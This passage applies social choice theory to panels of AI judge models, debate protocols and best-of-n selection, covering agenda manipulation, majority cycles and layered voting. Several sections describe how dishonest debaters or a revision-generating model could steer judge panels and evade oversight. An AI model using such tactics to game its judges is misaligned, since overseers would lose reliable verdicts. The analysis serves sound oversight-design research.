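Gold and List explain a reversal between choosing and pricing in the same way. One gamble offers an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1, and another offers a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. Both are worth $1.40 on average. People tended to prefer playing the safer gamble but asked a higher price for the riskier one. In a casino study with gambles like these, 81% of those who chose the safer gamble priced the riskier one higher. A judge model similarly makes a choice in pairwise comparison and a valuation in single scoring, so a similar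 reversal is conceivable. This is an analogy, since Gold and List discuss only people.

### Two ways to exploit the order

Whoever chooses the path may be able to choose the outcome. In the government example, a member who wants more defence spending would put the budgets first, and one who opposes it would put taxes first. List notes that an agenda setter needs enough information about the members' views, and enough computing power, to find a path that leads to the outcome they want.

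Fixing the path doesn't prevent strategic voting. Suppose the government always starts with taxes and puts defence last. The member who wants health care and defence could vote against health care. Health care would then fail, so defence would no longer conflict with earlier decisions and would pass. In the code-change example, if the order is P, Q, verdict, Judge 2 can get the change rejected by falsely voting that P fails.

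List also proves that if the order of questions makes no difference for a given set of votes, no single judge can gain by misreporting. This holds if extra votes for a proposition never turn its acceptance into rejection, and if judges never prefer an outcome that is further from their own views on some propositions and no closer on any. Path dependence is thus necessary for this kind of manipulation, but it doesn't guarantee that any one judge has a decisive vote to misuse.

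### Choosing which questions to ask

List's agenda setter changes the order of a fixed set of questions. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) studies the power to decide which questions the group considers. His example is a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise.

| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
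| Will prices rise? | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Does growth imply rising prices? | yes | yes | no | yes |

A direct vote on prices would go against the chair, so the chair removes that question and puts the other two to the board. Both pass, and together they imply that prices will rise.

Dietrich calls the set of questions the agenda. Its scope is everything that a complete and consistent set of answers would settle, including propositions that nobody votes on. Votes on P and Q, for instance, settle whether the code change should pass. He defines three kinds of protection against a change of agenda:

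- Basic agenda-insensitivity: if two agendas contain the same proposition, the group gives the same answer on it under both.
- Full agenda-insensitivity: the group reaches the same answer on every proposition within the scope of both agendas, even if it never votes on that proposition directly.
- Focal agenda-insensitivity: the group does so at least for propositions that every member accepts.

Majority voting on P doesn't depend on what else is on the agenda, so it has the basic protection wherever its answers are consistent. It lacks the full protection, because votes on P and Q imply acceptance while a direct vote leads to rejection. It can even lack the focal protection. In List and Pettit's example, all three workers oppose giving up their pay rise, but their votes on the three conditions imply that they should give it up.

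These protections rest on two axioms, one of which is the independence condition from the canonical theorem. Basic agenda-insensitivity requires independence and also requires that the rules for different agendas fit together.

The other axiom is implicit consensus preservation. If every member's views entail some proposition in the agenda's scope, the group's views must entail it too. Dietrich proves that this is equivalent to requiring the group's record always to match at least one member's. It is also equivalent to focal agenda-insensitivity, provided that the group adopts any complete record that all its members share. The strict unanimity rule violates the axiom because each judge of the code change thinks that at least one requirement holds, but the group records that both fail.

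By Dietrich's impossibility theorem, on almost every agenda, a rule that always returns complete and consistent answers can satisfy both axioms only if it is a dictatorship. The exceptions are agendas with at most two questions and agendas whose questions form a chain, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most 2% or at most 3%. On a chain, majority voting satisfies both axioms because it returns the answers of the middle member. The impossibility does hold for an agenda of P, Q and acceptance.

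Full agenda-insensitivity is even harder to achieve. On any agenda with more than one question, the only rules that satisfy it are dictatorships and rules that give the same answers whatever the votes. Basic agenda-insensitivity is easier to achieve because, combined with respect for unanimous records, it forces a dictatorship only on a smaller class of agendas. That class does not include the agenda of P, Q and acceptance when the designer has fixed how they connect.

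### Debate as a choice of path

In debate, the models under oversight help choose the questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original protocol, in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. The possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. An agent can win by exposing one flaw, even if its opponent made several arguments.

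Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's original total was right and she answers honestly, both halves are always correct, so Bob can't defeat her claim even though he chooses which half to examine.

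That guarantee depends on the judge. One can infer from List's theorem that a judge who gives contradictory answers to the sub-claims could reach opposite verdicts on different paths, and that a debater who controls the path could exploit this. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges as a possible remedy for individual bias, but using a panel as the judge could introduce such contradictions.

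Suppose a code change has three requirements and each of three judges thinks a different one fails. All three would reject the change. But if the critic may contest only one requirement, the panel will vote two to one that it holds, whichever one the critic picks, and the proposer will win the debate. If the critic could ask for a direct vote on the whole change, the critic would win unanimously. This is Dietrich's problem applied to debate, which he doesn't discuss.

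Irving and colleagues recognise a related difficulty. Many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. They propose that one agent summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They aren't sure this works in general, though it does when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition.

Making debaters commit to a claim in advance limits how far they can exploit the order of questions. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, an honest agent and a liar revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed. The experiment shows that commitment can help, but because the judge was a small classifier,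 it doesn't show how much commitment would help in a debate in ordinary language.

### When the critic can't find the flaw

Choosing the order of questions does little for a critic who doesn't know where the flaw is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals and asserts that no interval contains one. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but finding the false interval would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible. This is an obfuscated argument, one that both debaters know contains a flaw that neither can find.

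Prover–estimator debate changes who chooses the path of questions. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the gap between Bob's earlier probability for the sub-claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, human judgment replaces those estimates.

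Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of q sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, he can assign each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only 1/q. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1/q².

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, against any given prover, some estimator using moderately more computation can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. They find this estimator with an algorithm that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find the estimator instead. The required computation also grows exponentially with q, so each step can have only a few sub-claims.

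An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires flipping a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. The 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

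Checklists are more sensitive to small doubts. If q requirements must all hold, ρ equals q, because small doubts about different requirements can add up. In the three-worker example, a different worker doubts each condition, so every worker has a doubt. When the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects true claims as well as false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat rejecting true claims as the safer error, and suggest computer-checked proofs for claims that depend on every step.

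The protocol penalises the estimator when its answer about a claim conflicts with its answers about the claim's parts, which is the kind of inconsistency that causes path dependence in List's model. This connection is also an inference. The theory assumes reliable human judgment at the last step, so it doesn't remove contradictions in the human judge's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the remaining problems include systematic human error and debaters hiding information in sub-claims.

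### Ways out, and when a fixed order makes sense

For panels, List considers giving up each of the theorem's three main conditions. If the panel doesn't have to decide every question, it can accept only propositions with unanimous support, which removes all path dependence. Requiring a large enough supermajority instead removes only strong path dependence. If the judges don't need equal weight, one judge can decide everything, but this works only if that judge is consistent, and Gold and List's examples are a reason not to assume so.

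The remaining option is to rely on unidimensional alignment among the judges. With this alignment, a panel with an odd number of judges returns the middle judge's views regardless of the order of the questions. List distinguishes between forbidding judges to express views that break this pattern and finding that such views don't occur in practice. A pipeline designer could check past votes to see whether such views occur, though a new type of task might break the pattern.

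A fixed order can also be reasonable when there is a reason for earlier answers to bind later ones. Some propositions may be weightier than others, or logically prior to them. A court may have to follow precedent, and a government may lose credibility or money if it reverses a decision. There is a case for settling P and Q before the verdict on the code change, because they are the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. A pipeline might instead put a check first because it uses few resources. That is a good reason to ask a question early, but it doesn't justify letting the answer override a later majority.

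Ten questions can be asked in 3,628,800 orders, but a designer can find out whether the order matters without trying them all. By List's theorems, it is enough to have a panel with an odd number of members vote on all ten questions independently, then check whether the majority answers are consistent. If they are, every order gives the same record. If they aren't, some orders give contradictory records, and the pipeline can send the case to a person. The check requires votes on every question, so the pipeline can't save computation by stopping at the first failed requirement.

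## Theory: how the order of comparisons picks the winner

The order of comparisons can also matter when a pipeline chooses among several outputs. Suppose a coding agent writes three candidate fixes, A, B and C, and three judge models compare them in pairs. Each judge looks at one criterion, as in Guan and Du's tournament.

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
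| Safety | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

The correctness and clarity judges prefer A to B, the correctness and safety judges prefer B to C, and the safety and clarity judges prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each judge's own ranking is transitive, but whichever candidate the panel chooses, two of the three judges prefer the same alternative.

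A knockout still produces a winner. With three candidates, two meet first and the third waits for the winner.

| Sits out | First match | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

Whichever candidate sits out the first match wins. The only candidate that could have beaten the winner is eliminated in that first match, so the record looks equally decisive each time, with both matches decided by a majority.

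If three judges ranked three candidates at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. This is only a reference point, since judges who respond to what they read don't rank at random. A single judge model can also contradict itself across pairs, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found such cycles to be common. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found a cycle in HELM, a public collection of language-model test results, by treating accuracy, speed and brevity on formal logic questions as three voters. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

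### Adding a candidate

Without C, the panel prefers A to B by two votes to one. If C is added and meets A first, C beats A and then loses to B, so B wins. No judge has changed any opinion, and C's only effect is to eliminate A. If C meets B first instead, B beats C and then loses to A, so A still wins. In best-of-n, each extra sample adds a candidate, so drawing one more answer could change which of the earlier ones the pipeline keeps.

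A candidate can even win a knockout when every judge ranks another candidate above it. Suppose D is a slightly worse version of A, and each judge ranks it directly below A. C beats A, B beats C, and D then beats B to win the knockout, because the correctness and clarity judges rank both A and D above B.

That example uses a chain, in which each winner meets one new candidate. D can't win a balanced knockout of four, where everyone starts in the first round. Any candidate that beats A also beats D, so D would lose to whichever candidate had eliminated A. With eight candidates D can win, for example if the other four are near-copies of B that the judges rank next to it. Sampling one model many times could easily produce such near-copies.

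### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. His theorem concerns any function that turns the judges' rankings into a ranking for the panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the function gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
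- Weak Pareto: if every judge strictly prefers x to y, so does the panel.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no judge whose strict preferences the panel always adopts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the panel's ranking of x and y depends only on how each judge ranks x against y.

With three or more options and at least two judges, no function satisfies all five.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that meets the other four conditions produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. For some combination, the cycle includes every option, so none ranks first.

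Arrow later defended social ordering on the grounds that transitivity makes a choice independent of the path that leads to it. Charles Plott made this idea precise in 1973. He considered a procedure that divides the candidates into groups, chooses a winner from each group, then chooses among those winners. The procedure is path independent if every division leads to the same final choice. In the cycle, A and B win the groups {A, B} and {B, C}, and A then beats B. If the groups are instead {A, C} and {B, C}, C and B win them, and B then beats C.

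Path independence requires only that the panel's strict preferences be transitive, which is slightly weaker than requiring a full ordering. But Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing the requirement in this way while keeping Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members can each block any preference that goes against their own.

### What each selection method gives up

| Method | Condition it gives up | Result in the cycle |
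|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Social ordering | The candidate that sits out wins |
| Comparison with a fixed baseline | Independence, and sometimes weak Pareto | The candidate that beats the baseline wins |
| Total of ranking points | Independence | Three-way tie |
| Round-robin, counting wins | Independence | Three-way tie |

In a knockout, each match depends only on the two candidates in it, as independence requires. But no single ranking of the candidates is consistent with all the panel's choices, because the panel picks A when the candidates are A and B but can pick B when C is added.

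With a fixed baseline, judges compare every candidate with the same reference output, and the pipeline ranks the candidates by the votes they win against it. The choice of baseline affects the result much as the arrangement of a bracket would. If C is the baseline, B gets two votes and A gets one, so B finishes ahead of A even though the panel prefers A to B. With A as the baseline, C finishes ahead of B, and with B as the baseline, A finishes ahead of C. The method can also miss a unanimous preference. If all the judges prefer both A and B to the baseline, they tie, even if every judge thinks A is better than B.

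Ranking points, also called the Borda count, give a candidate more points the higher a judge ranks it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how adding an option can change the winner. Three of five people prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green is added, those three rank blue, red, green, and the other two rank red, green, blue. With two points for first place and one for second, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red now wins, although three people still rank blue first. This example has no cycle, since blue beats both of the others in direct votes, so a knockout would choose blue in any order.

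Maura-Rivero and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict their choices. They rely on an earlier theorem that the standard version in effect ranks outputs by Borda count. The mix of outputs in the training comparisons could therefore influence which answers the reward model scores highest. Gordienko and colleagues find a similar instability in benchmark rankings that average several metrics.

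A round-robin that counts wins doesn't depend on a bracket, but its ranking of two candidates can still depend on the other candidates. Even if the panel prefers A to B, B finishes higher if it wins at least two more matches against the other candidates than A does.

Arrow's theorem assumes that judges submit only rankings. Scores and grades contain more information, since a judge who grades A "good" and B "acceptable" ranks them the same way as one who grades A "good" and B "terrible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are adapted to grades. Adding C doesn't affect the grades of A or B. But the judges must understand the grades in the same way. If their thresholds for each grade can differ widely, grades give the panel no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's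 applies.

This escape also assumes that a judge would give a candidate the same grade whatever came before it. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models voters who approve an acceptable option only if it is better than everything they have seen so far. Suppose two voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees a first, a gets five approvals and b gets three. If everyone sees b first, b gets five and a gets two. In this model, the only approval-based rules unaffected by presentation order are those that ignore the votes. The model draws on research about human contrast effects, so whether it fits judge models is an empirical question.

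Another option is to choose at random when there is no clear winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries. These give probability 1 to a candidate that beats every other, and probability 1/3 to each candidate in the three-way cycle. An agenda setter then can't pick the winner by arranging matches, but two runs on identical votes can return different outputs.

### When majorities can't cycle

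Arrow's unrestricted domain condition may be too strong, because some combinations of rankings may never occur. Duncan Black studied one such case in 1948. In it, the candidates lie along a scale, such as from the briefest answer to the most detailed, and each judge has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. With an odd number of judges, the majority's preferences are transitive, and the median judge's favourite beats every other candidate.

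Unlike unidimensional alignment, which orders the judges along a scale, single-peakedness orders the candidates. When three candidates lie along a scale, single-peaked rankings never put the middle one last. The correctness, safety and clarity judges don't meet this condition, because each of A, B and C is last on one judge's list. When each judge on a panel applies a different criterion, there is no particular reason to expect single-peaked rankings. In the HELM data, Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked rankings on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. Designers would therefore have to check for the pattern in their own panels' votes.

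### What the bracket can't change

A bracket is one way of placing the candidates in a knockout. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues count n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ different brackets for n candidates in *Fixing Balanced Knockout and Double Elimination Tournaments*. Dividing by 2ⁿ⁻¹ removes duplicates, because swapping the two sides of any of the n − 1 matches leaves the bracket unchanged. There are three brackets for four candidates, 315 for eight, and 638,512,875 for 16.

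Suppose every pair of candidates has a fixed result, with no ties. A candidate that beats every other wins all 315 brackets, and one that loses to every other wins none. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament* that a candidate outside every cycle can win only if no other candidate beats it. If there are no cycles, every bracket has the same winner.

Even with a cycle, only a candidate in the top cycle can win a knockout. The top cycle is the set of candidates from which a chain of wins leads to every other candidate. The winner has such a chain because it beat its opponents, who had beaten theirs. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2021), in *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, describe the top cycle as one of the oldest ways to identify the strongest options. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and each beats all five remaining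 candidates. No bracket can make one of the five win, and by symmetry A, B and C each win 105 of the 315 brackets.

A candidate in the top cycle can't always win a balanced knockout, even with the most favorable bracket. The winner of an eight-candidate bracket must beat three opponents, so a candidate that beats only two of the other seven can't win. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) prove in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* that the candidate with the most round-robin wins can always win under at least one bracket.

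*Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) describes another sufficient condition, which Vassilevska Williams proved in 2010. A candidate is a king if, for every opponent that beats it, it beats someone who beats that opponent. A king can win some bracket if it beats at least half the candidates in the knockout, such as four out of eight.

In a large pool, almost any candidate can win if the bracket is chosen to suit them. Kim and colleagues consider n candidates ranked by true strength, where a weaker candidate beats a stronger one with a small probability p. As n grows, every candidate, even the weakest, almost certainly has a winning bracket if p is at least a constant multiple of (ln n)/n. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove the same when the chance of an upset varies from pair to pair. Ignoring the constant, the threshold is about 0.7% for 1,000 candidates and 26% for eight, so the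 result is much more worrying for large pools. No known fast method always finds a favourable bracket, but with eight candidates an agenda setter can try all 315.

### Judges who look ahead

So far, each judge has voted for the candidate it prefers in every match. In 1969 Robin Farquharson analysed what he called sophisticated voting, in which voters know the whole schedule and one another's preferences, and work backwards from the last vote.

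Suppose A meets B first and C waits. If the judges vote sincerely, A eliminates B and then loses to C. Judges that look ahead take into account that A would lose the final to C, while B would win it, so the first match decides whether C or B wins overall. The correctness judge ranks C last, so it votes for B instead of its first choice, A. The safety judge votes for B either way, so B wins.

The order still determines the winner when voters look ahead, but the winner is different. If an agenda setter expected sincere votes and held C back to help it, C would lose. Horan notes in *Agendas with Priority* that an option that loses to every other can't win any such sequence of majority votes, because it would lose the last vote and sophisticated voters therefore disregard it.

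A judge model that is given only two outputs and no information about the bracket has no basis for this kind of planning. Its votes are therefore more honest, but an agenda setter can also more easily predict the result.

### From one option to almost any other

The strongest claims about agenda setters come from spatial models, in which every option is a point in a space. For a chatbot's answers, the dimensions could be length and caution. Each judge has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it.

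On a single dimension, Black's result applies and the median judge's ideal point beats every other option. With two dimensions, an unbeaten option rarely exists. A median line is a line with no more than half of the judges' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it, a result that Feld, Grofman and Miller attribute to Plott (1967) in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). If three judges' ideal points form a triangle, its sides are median lines and no point lies on all three, so every option can be beaten.

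*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when every option loses to some other option by majority vote, a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this result to much more general preferences. The chain can end at an option that everyone likes less than the one it started from.

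In a small example, the judges' ideal points are (0, 0), (40, 0) and (0, 40). Voting starts from option S, and the judges compare each new option with the winner of the previous vote.

| Option | Position | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Judges who prefer it to the option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | – |
| T | (29, 29) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 2 and 3 |
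| U | (29, −28) | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | 1 and 2 |
| V | (67, 11) | 67.9 | 29.2 | 73.0 | 2 and 3 |
| W | (−66, 11) | 66.9 | 106.6 | 72.1 | 1 and 3 |

At every step, two judges gain a little and the third loses a lot. After four votes the panel has chosen W, which is more than twice as far from every judge's ideal as S is.

Feld and colleagues list the assumptions behind the idea of an all-powerful agenda setter, most of which McKelvey had recognised:

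- The setter knows every voter's preferences.
- Voters act on tiny differences, such as the one between 31.6 and 31.0 in the first vote above.
- Voters vote sincerely, either because the setter reveals the options one at a time or because they don't plan ahead.
- The starting option can enter the voting first and need not return at the end.
- The setter can introduce as many options as it likes, however different they are.

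Relaxing these assumptions considerably reduces the setter's power. If voters know the full agenda and look ahead, the setter can't reach any option that the starting option covers. Option A covers option B if A beats B and also beats everything that B beats. Feld and colleagues measure disagreement by the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The smaller the yolk, the more votes it takes to move the outcome away from the centre, and the more wildly the proposals have to jump around.

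A best-of-n pipeline has a finite set of finished outputs, so the intermediate options that the chain of comparisons needs may not exist. Without T in the example, S beats U, V and W and wins every bracket among them. A balanced bracket is another obstacle, because the winner of an eight-candidate knockout needs three wins and W beats only one of the other four options. Judge models may also declare a tie between two nearly equal answers, or choose one for its position in the prompt, and either could break the chain. Sincere voting is the assumption that judge models seem most likely to satisfy.

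McKelvey's result is more relevant when a model can write new candidates between votes. Suppose a pipeline repeatedly generates a revised answer and keeps the revision whenever the panel prefers it to the current version. A model that chose the revisions and could predict the votes would be in much the same position as McKelvey's agenda setter. The final answer could be worse than the first by every judge's standards, even though each revision won a fair vote.

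Under the usual British and American parliamentary rules, the status quo enters the voting last, so a proposal passes only if a majority prefers it to the status quo. In the example, a final vote between W and S would restore S unanimously. A revision pipeline could likewise compare its final answer with the first. This would prevent the panel from ending up with an answer that a majority likes less than the original, but the agenda setter could still choose among all the options that beat the original.

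## Theory: how layers of overseers change the outcome

A pipeline can also divide its judges into groups. Suppose nine judge models review the code change in three groups of three. Each group votes, and the majority of the groups decides.

| | Accept | Reject | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| Group 2 | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| Group 3 | 0 | 3 | Reject |
| All nine | 4 | 5 | |

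Two of the three groups accept, so the change passes, although five of the nine judges would reject it. Four votes are enough because each accepting group accepts by two votes to one, while three of the five opposing votes are in the third group. The result depends on how the judges are grouped. If we divided them into threes at random, the change would pass in 3 of 14 cases, or about 21%.

Adding layers lowers the smallest share of judges that can win. If three such panels of nine send their verdicts to a further majority vote, eight judges out of 27 can win. Winning at each layer takes two groups out of three, so with k layers the smallest winning share is (2/3)ᵏ. That is 30% for three layers and 20% for four. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) proves that no hierarchy of majority votes can go lower for the same number of voters if every voter has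 an equivalent position in it. If positions can differ, the minority can be tiny. For example, if 1,000 voters form one group of 998 and two groups of one, the two voters in groups of their own can outvote the other 998.

A hierarchy of equal groups is fair in the sense that no judge has a special role. But it violates anonymity, because two judges in different groups can change the verdict by swapping votes. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority voting is the only rule for two options that is anonymous, treats both options alike, and lets any added support break a tie.

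These small winning minorities need a favourable arrangement. When chance assigns the groups, layers usually crush a minority. *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of voting models inspired by physics, follows a view held by a share p of a large population. After one round of majority votes in random groups of three, the share of groups that back it is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is below one half, p′ is smaller than p. A view that starts at 43% falls below 1% after seven rounds. But if the groups are suitably arranged, a view held by about 6%, or (2/3)⁷, could win the same seven-layer hierarchy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who chooses the groups.

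### Medians of medians

Scores behave in the same way. Suppose the nine judges rate an answer from 1 to 10, and each group reports its median.

| | Scores | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8, 8, 2 | 8 |
| Group 2 | 8, 8, 3 | 8 |
| Group 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 |

The median of the three medians is 8, while the median of all nine scores is 3. Again, four judges have prevailed over five.

Layering medians weakens their resistance to a few wild scores. Statisticians measure that resistance by the breakdown point, roughly the smallest fraction of the data someone would have to change to shift the result drastically. Tang and Phillips (2016) prove in *The Robustness of Estimator Composition* that, under mild conditions, the breakdown point of a layered estimate is the product of the breakdown points of its layers. The median of a large group has a breakdown point of about one half, so a median of medians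 over large groups has one of about a quarter, and a third layer reduces it to about an eighth.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

A designer may care more about how often the panel is right than about which minority could win. Condorcet's jury theorem, also from 1785, is the classic result on this question. It assumes that one of two verdicts is correct, that each judge finds it with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the judges err independently. The probability that a majority is right then rises with each pair of judges added to an odd panel, and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares such judges to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the share of correct ones settles near p, so a majority are correct.

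Layered votes benefit from extra judges too, but less. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the chances of a correct verdict are:

| Judges | Layers of threes | One direct vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| 27 | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| 81 | 99.5% | 99.99% |

With nine judges, the grouping can matter only when they split five to four. The correct side has the five votes 17.2% of the time and the four votes 7.4% of the time. Either way, a random grouping reverses the result with probability 3/14. It therefore overturns a correct verdict 3.7% of the time and corrects a wrong one 1.6% of the time, which accounts for the loss of 2.1 percentage points. That loss may be acceptable if there is a practical reason for the groups, but it grows with more judges. With 27, the layered panel makes almost three times as many errors as the direct vote.

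Böttcher and Kernell (2021) prove in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* that a direct majority vote is more accurate than a layered one with the same number of voters. This holds for any number of layers and any odd group size, as long as the voters are independent and all have the same probability of being right, between one half and 1. For large two-layer panels, the least accurate design has as many groups as there are members in each group. This design also allows the smallest minority to win. With 81 voters, a direct vote takes 41 votes to win, three groups of 27 take as few as 28, and nine groups of nine take as few as 25.

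These results reverse when judges are wrong more often than right. On questions where each judge has a 30% chance of being right, three groups of three reach the correct verdict 12.0% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a direct vote of nine. Both methods are too inaccurate to be useful on such questions, but the reversal matters because judges with an average accuracy of 70% can still face many of them.

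The reversal also complicates the independence assumption. As with Dietrich and List's argument for the median, that assumption fails when judges share evidence, as judge models often do. One repair is to assume that judges err independently when their shared circumstances are held fixed. But then the theorem requires each judge to be right more than half the time under every combination of circumstances, including when all of them have read the same misleading document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because holding more of the shared circumstances fixed makes independence more believable but competence less so.

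### Groups of unequal size

Direct voting can lose its advantage when the better judges often abstain. In an example from Böttcher and Kernell, three groups have five members each. In two groups, two members abstain and the other three are each right 90% of the time. In the third group, everyone votes and each member is right 10% of the time. A direct vote of the 11 participants is right only 68.5% of the time, because the poor judges cast five of the 11 votes. If each group instead casts one vote for its majority's choice, the result is right 94.5% of the time, because the poor judges control only one of the three groups.

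Something similar could happen in a panel of models if careful judges often answer "cannot assess" while careless ones always give a verdict. Grouping would then preserve the careful judges' weight, but only if the designer had put careful and careless judges in separate groups. If all the judges are equally accurate, abstention is no reason to prefer grouping, even when some groups abstain more than others.

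Groups of different sizes may also deserve different weights. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit*, look for weights that keep a council's weighted vote as close as possible, on average, to the margin in a direct vote of the whole population. If members of a group share a bias and the groups' biases are independent, the best weight is proportional to the group's size. If the groups' biases are correlated, the best weight is a constant plus a part proportional to size. The US Electoral College has this form, since each state gets two electors plus a number roughly proportional to its population.

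For a panel with nine judges from one vendor and three from another, correlated biases would therefore be a reason to give the smaller group more than a quarter of the weight. The analogy is loose because the formulas are for very large groups and aim to match a direct vote, which is only worth matching if it is accurate.

### Rules that ignore the grouping

The simplest way to keep the grouping from affecting the outcome is for each group to pass on its full vote count. The three groups in the first example would report 2–1, 2–1 and 0–3, which add up to 4–5, so the pipeline would reject the change. A three-judge group has four possible counts, so reporting the count takes two bits instead of the one needed for the verdict alone.

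Other rules need different totals. For an average, each group has to report the sum of its scores and the number of judges. For a median, it has to report how many judges gave each score, since group medians can't be combined into the overall median. With full totals, every grouping gives the same answer as one large panel. But a large panel can still have majority cycles and contradictory findings.

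H. Peyton Young's consistency axiom requires a voting rule to respect agreement between two separate groups of voters choosing from the same candidates. If at least one candidate wins in both groups, perhaps tied with others, then the winners for all the voters together must be exactly the candidates that won in both. Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy this axiom, treat voters alike and candidates alike, and meet a technical continuity condition. A scoring rule gives each candidate a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking and adds them up. Examples include the Borda count and counting only first places.

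Choosing by pairwise majorities can violate the axiom. Here six judges sit in one group and three in another:

| Ranking, best to worst | Judges in group 1 | Judges in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 2 |

Group 1 has a symmetrical majority cycle, so any rule that treats all judges equally and all candidates equally must declare a three-way tie. In group 2, A beats both of the others, so A is the only candidate among the winners in both groups. Yet when all nine judges vote together, C beats both A and B by five votes to four. The Borda count, with two points for first place and one for second, gives A 11 points, C 10 and B 6, so A still wins. No rule that treats all judges equally and all candidates equally can both satisfy Young's axiom and always choose the candidate that beats every other when there is one.

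### When a group passes on only its result

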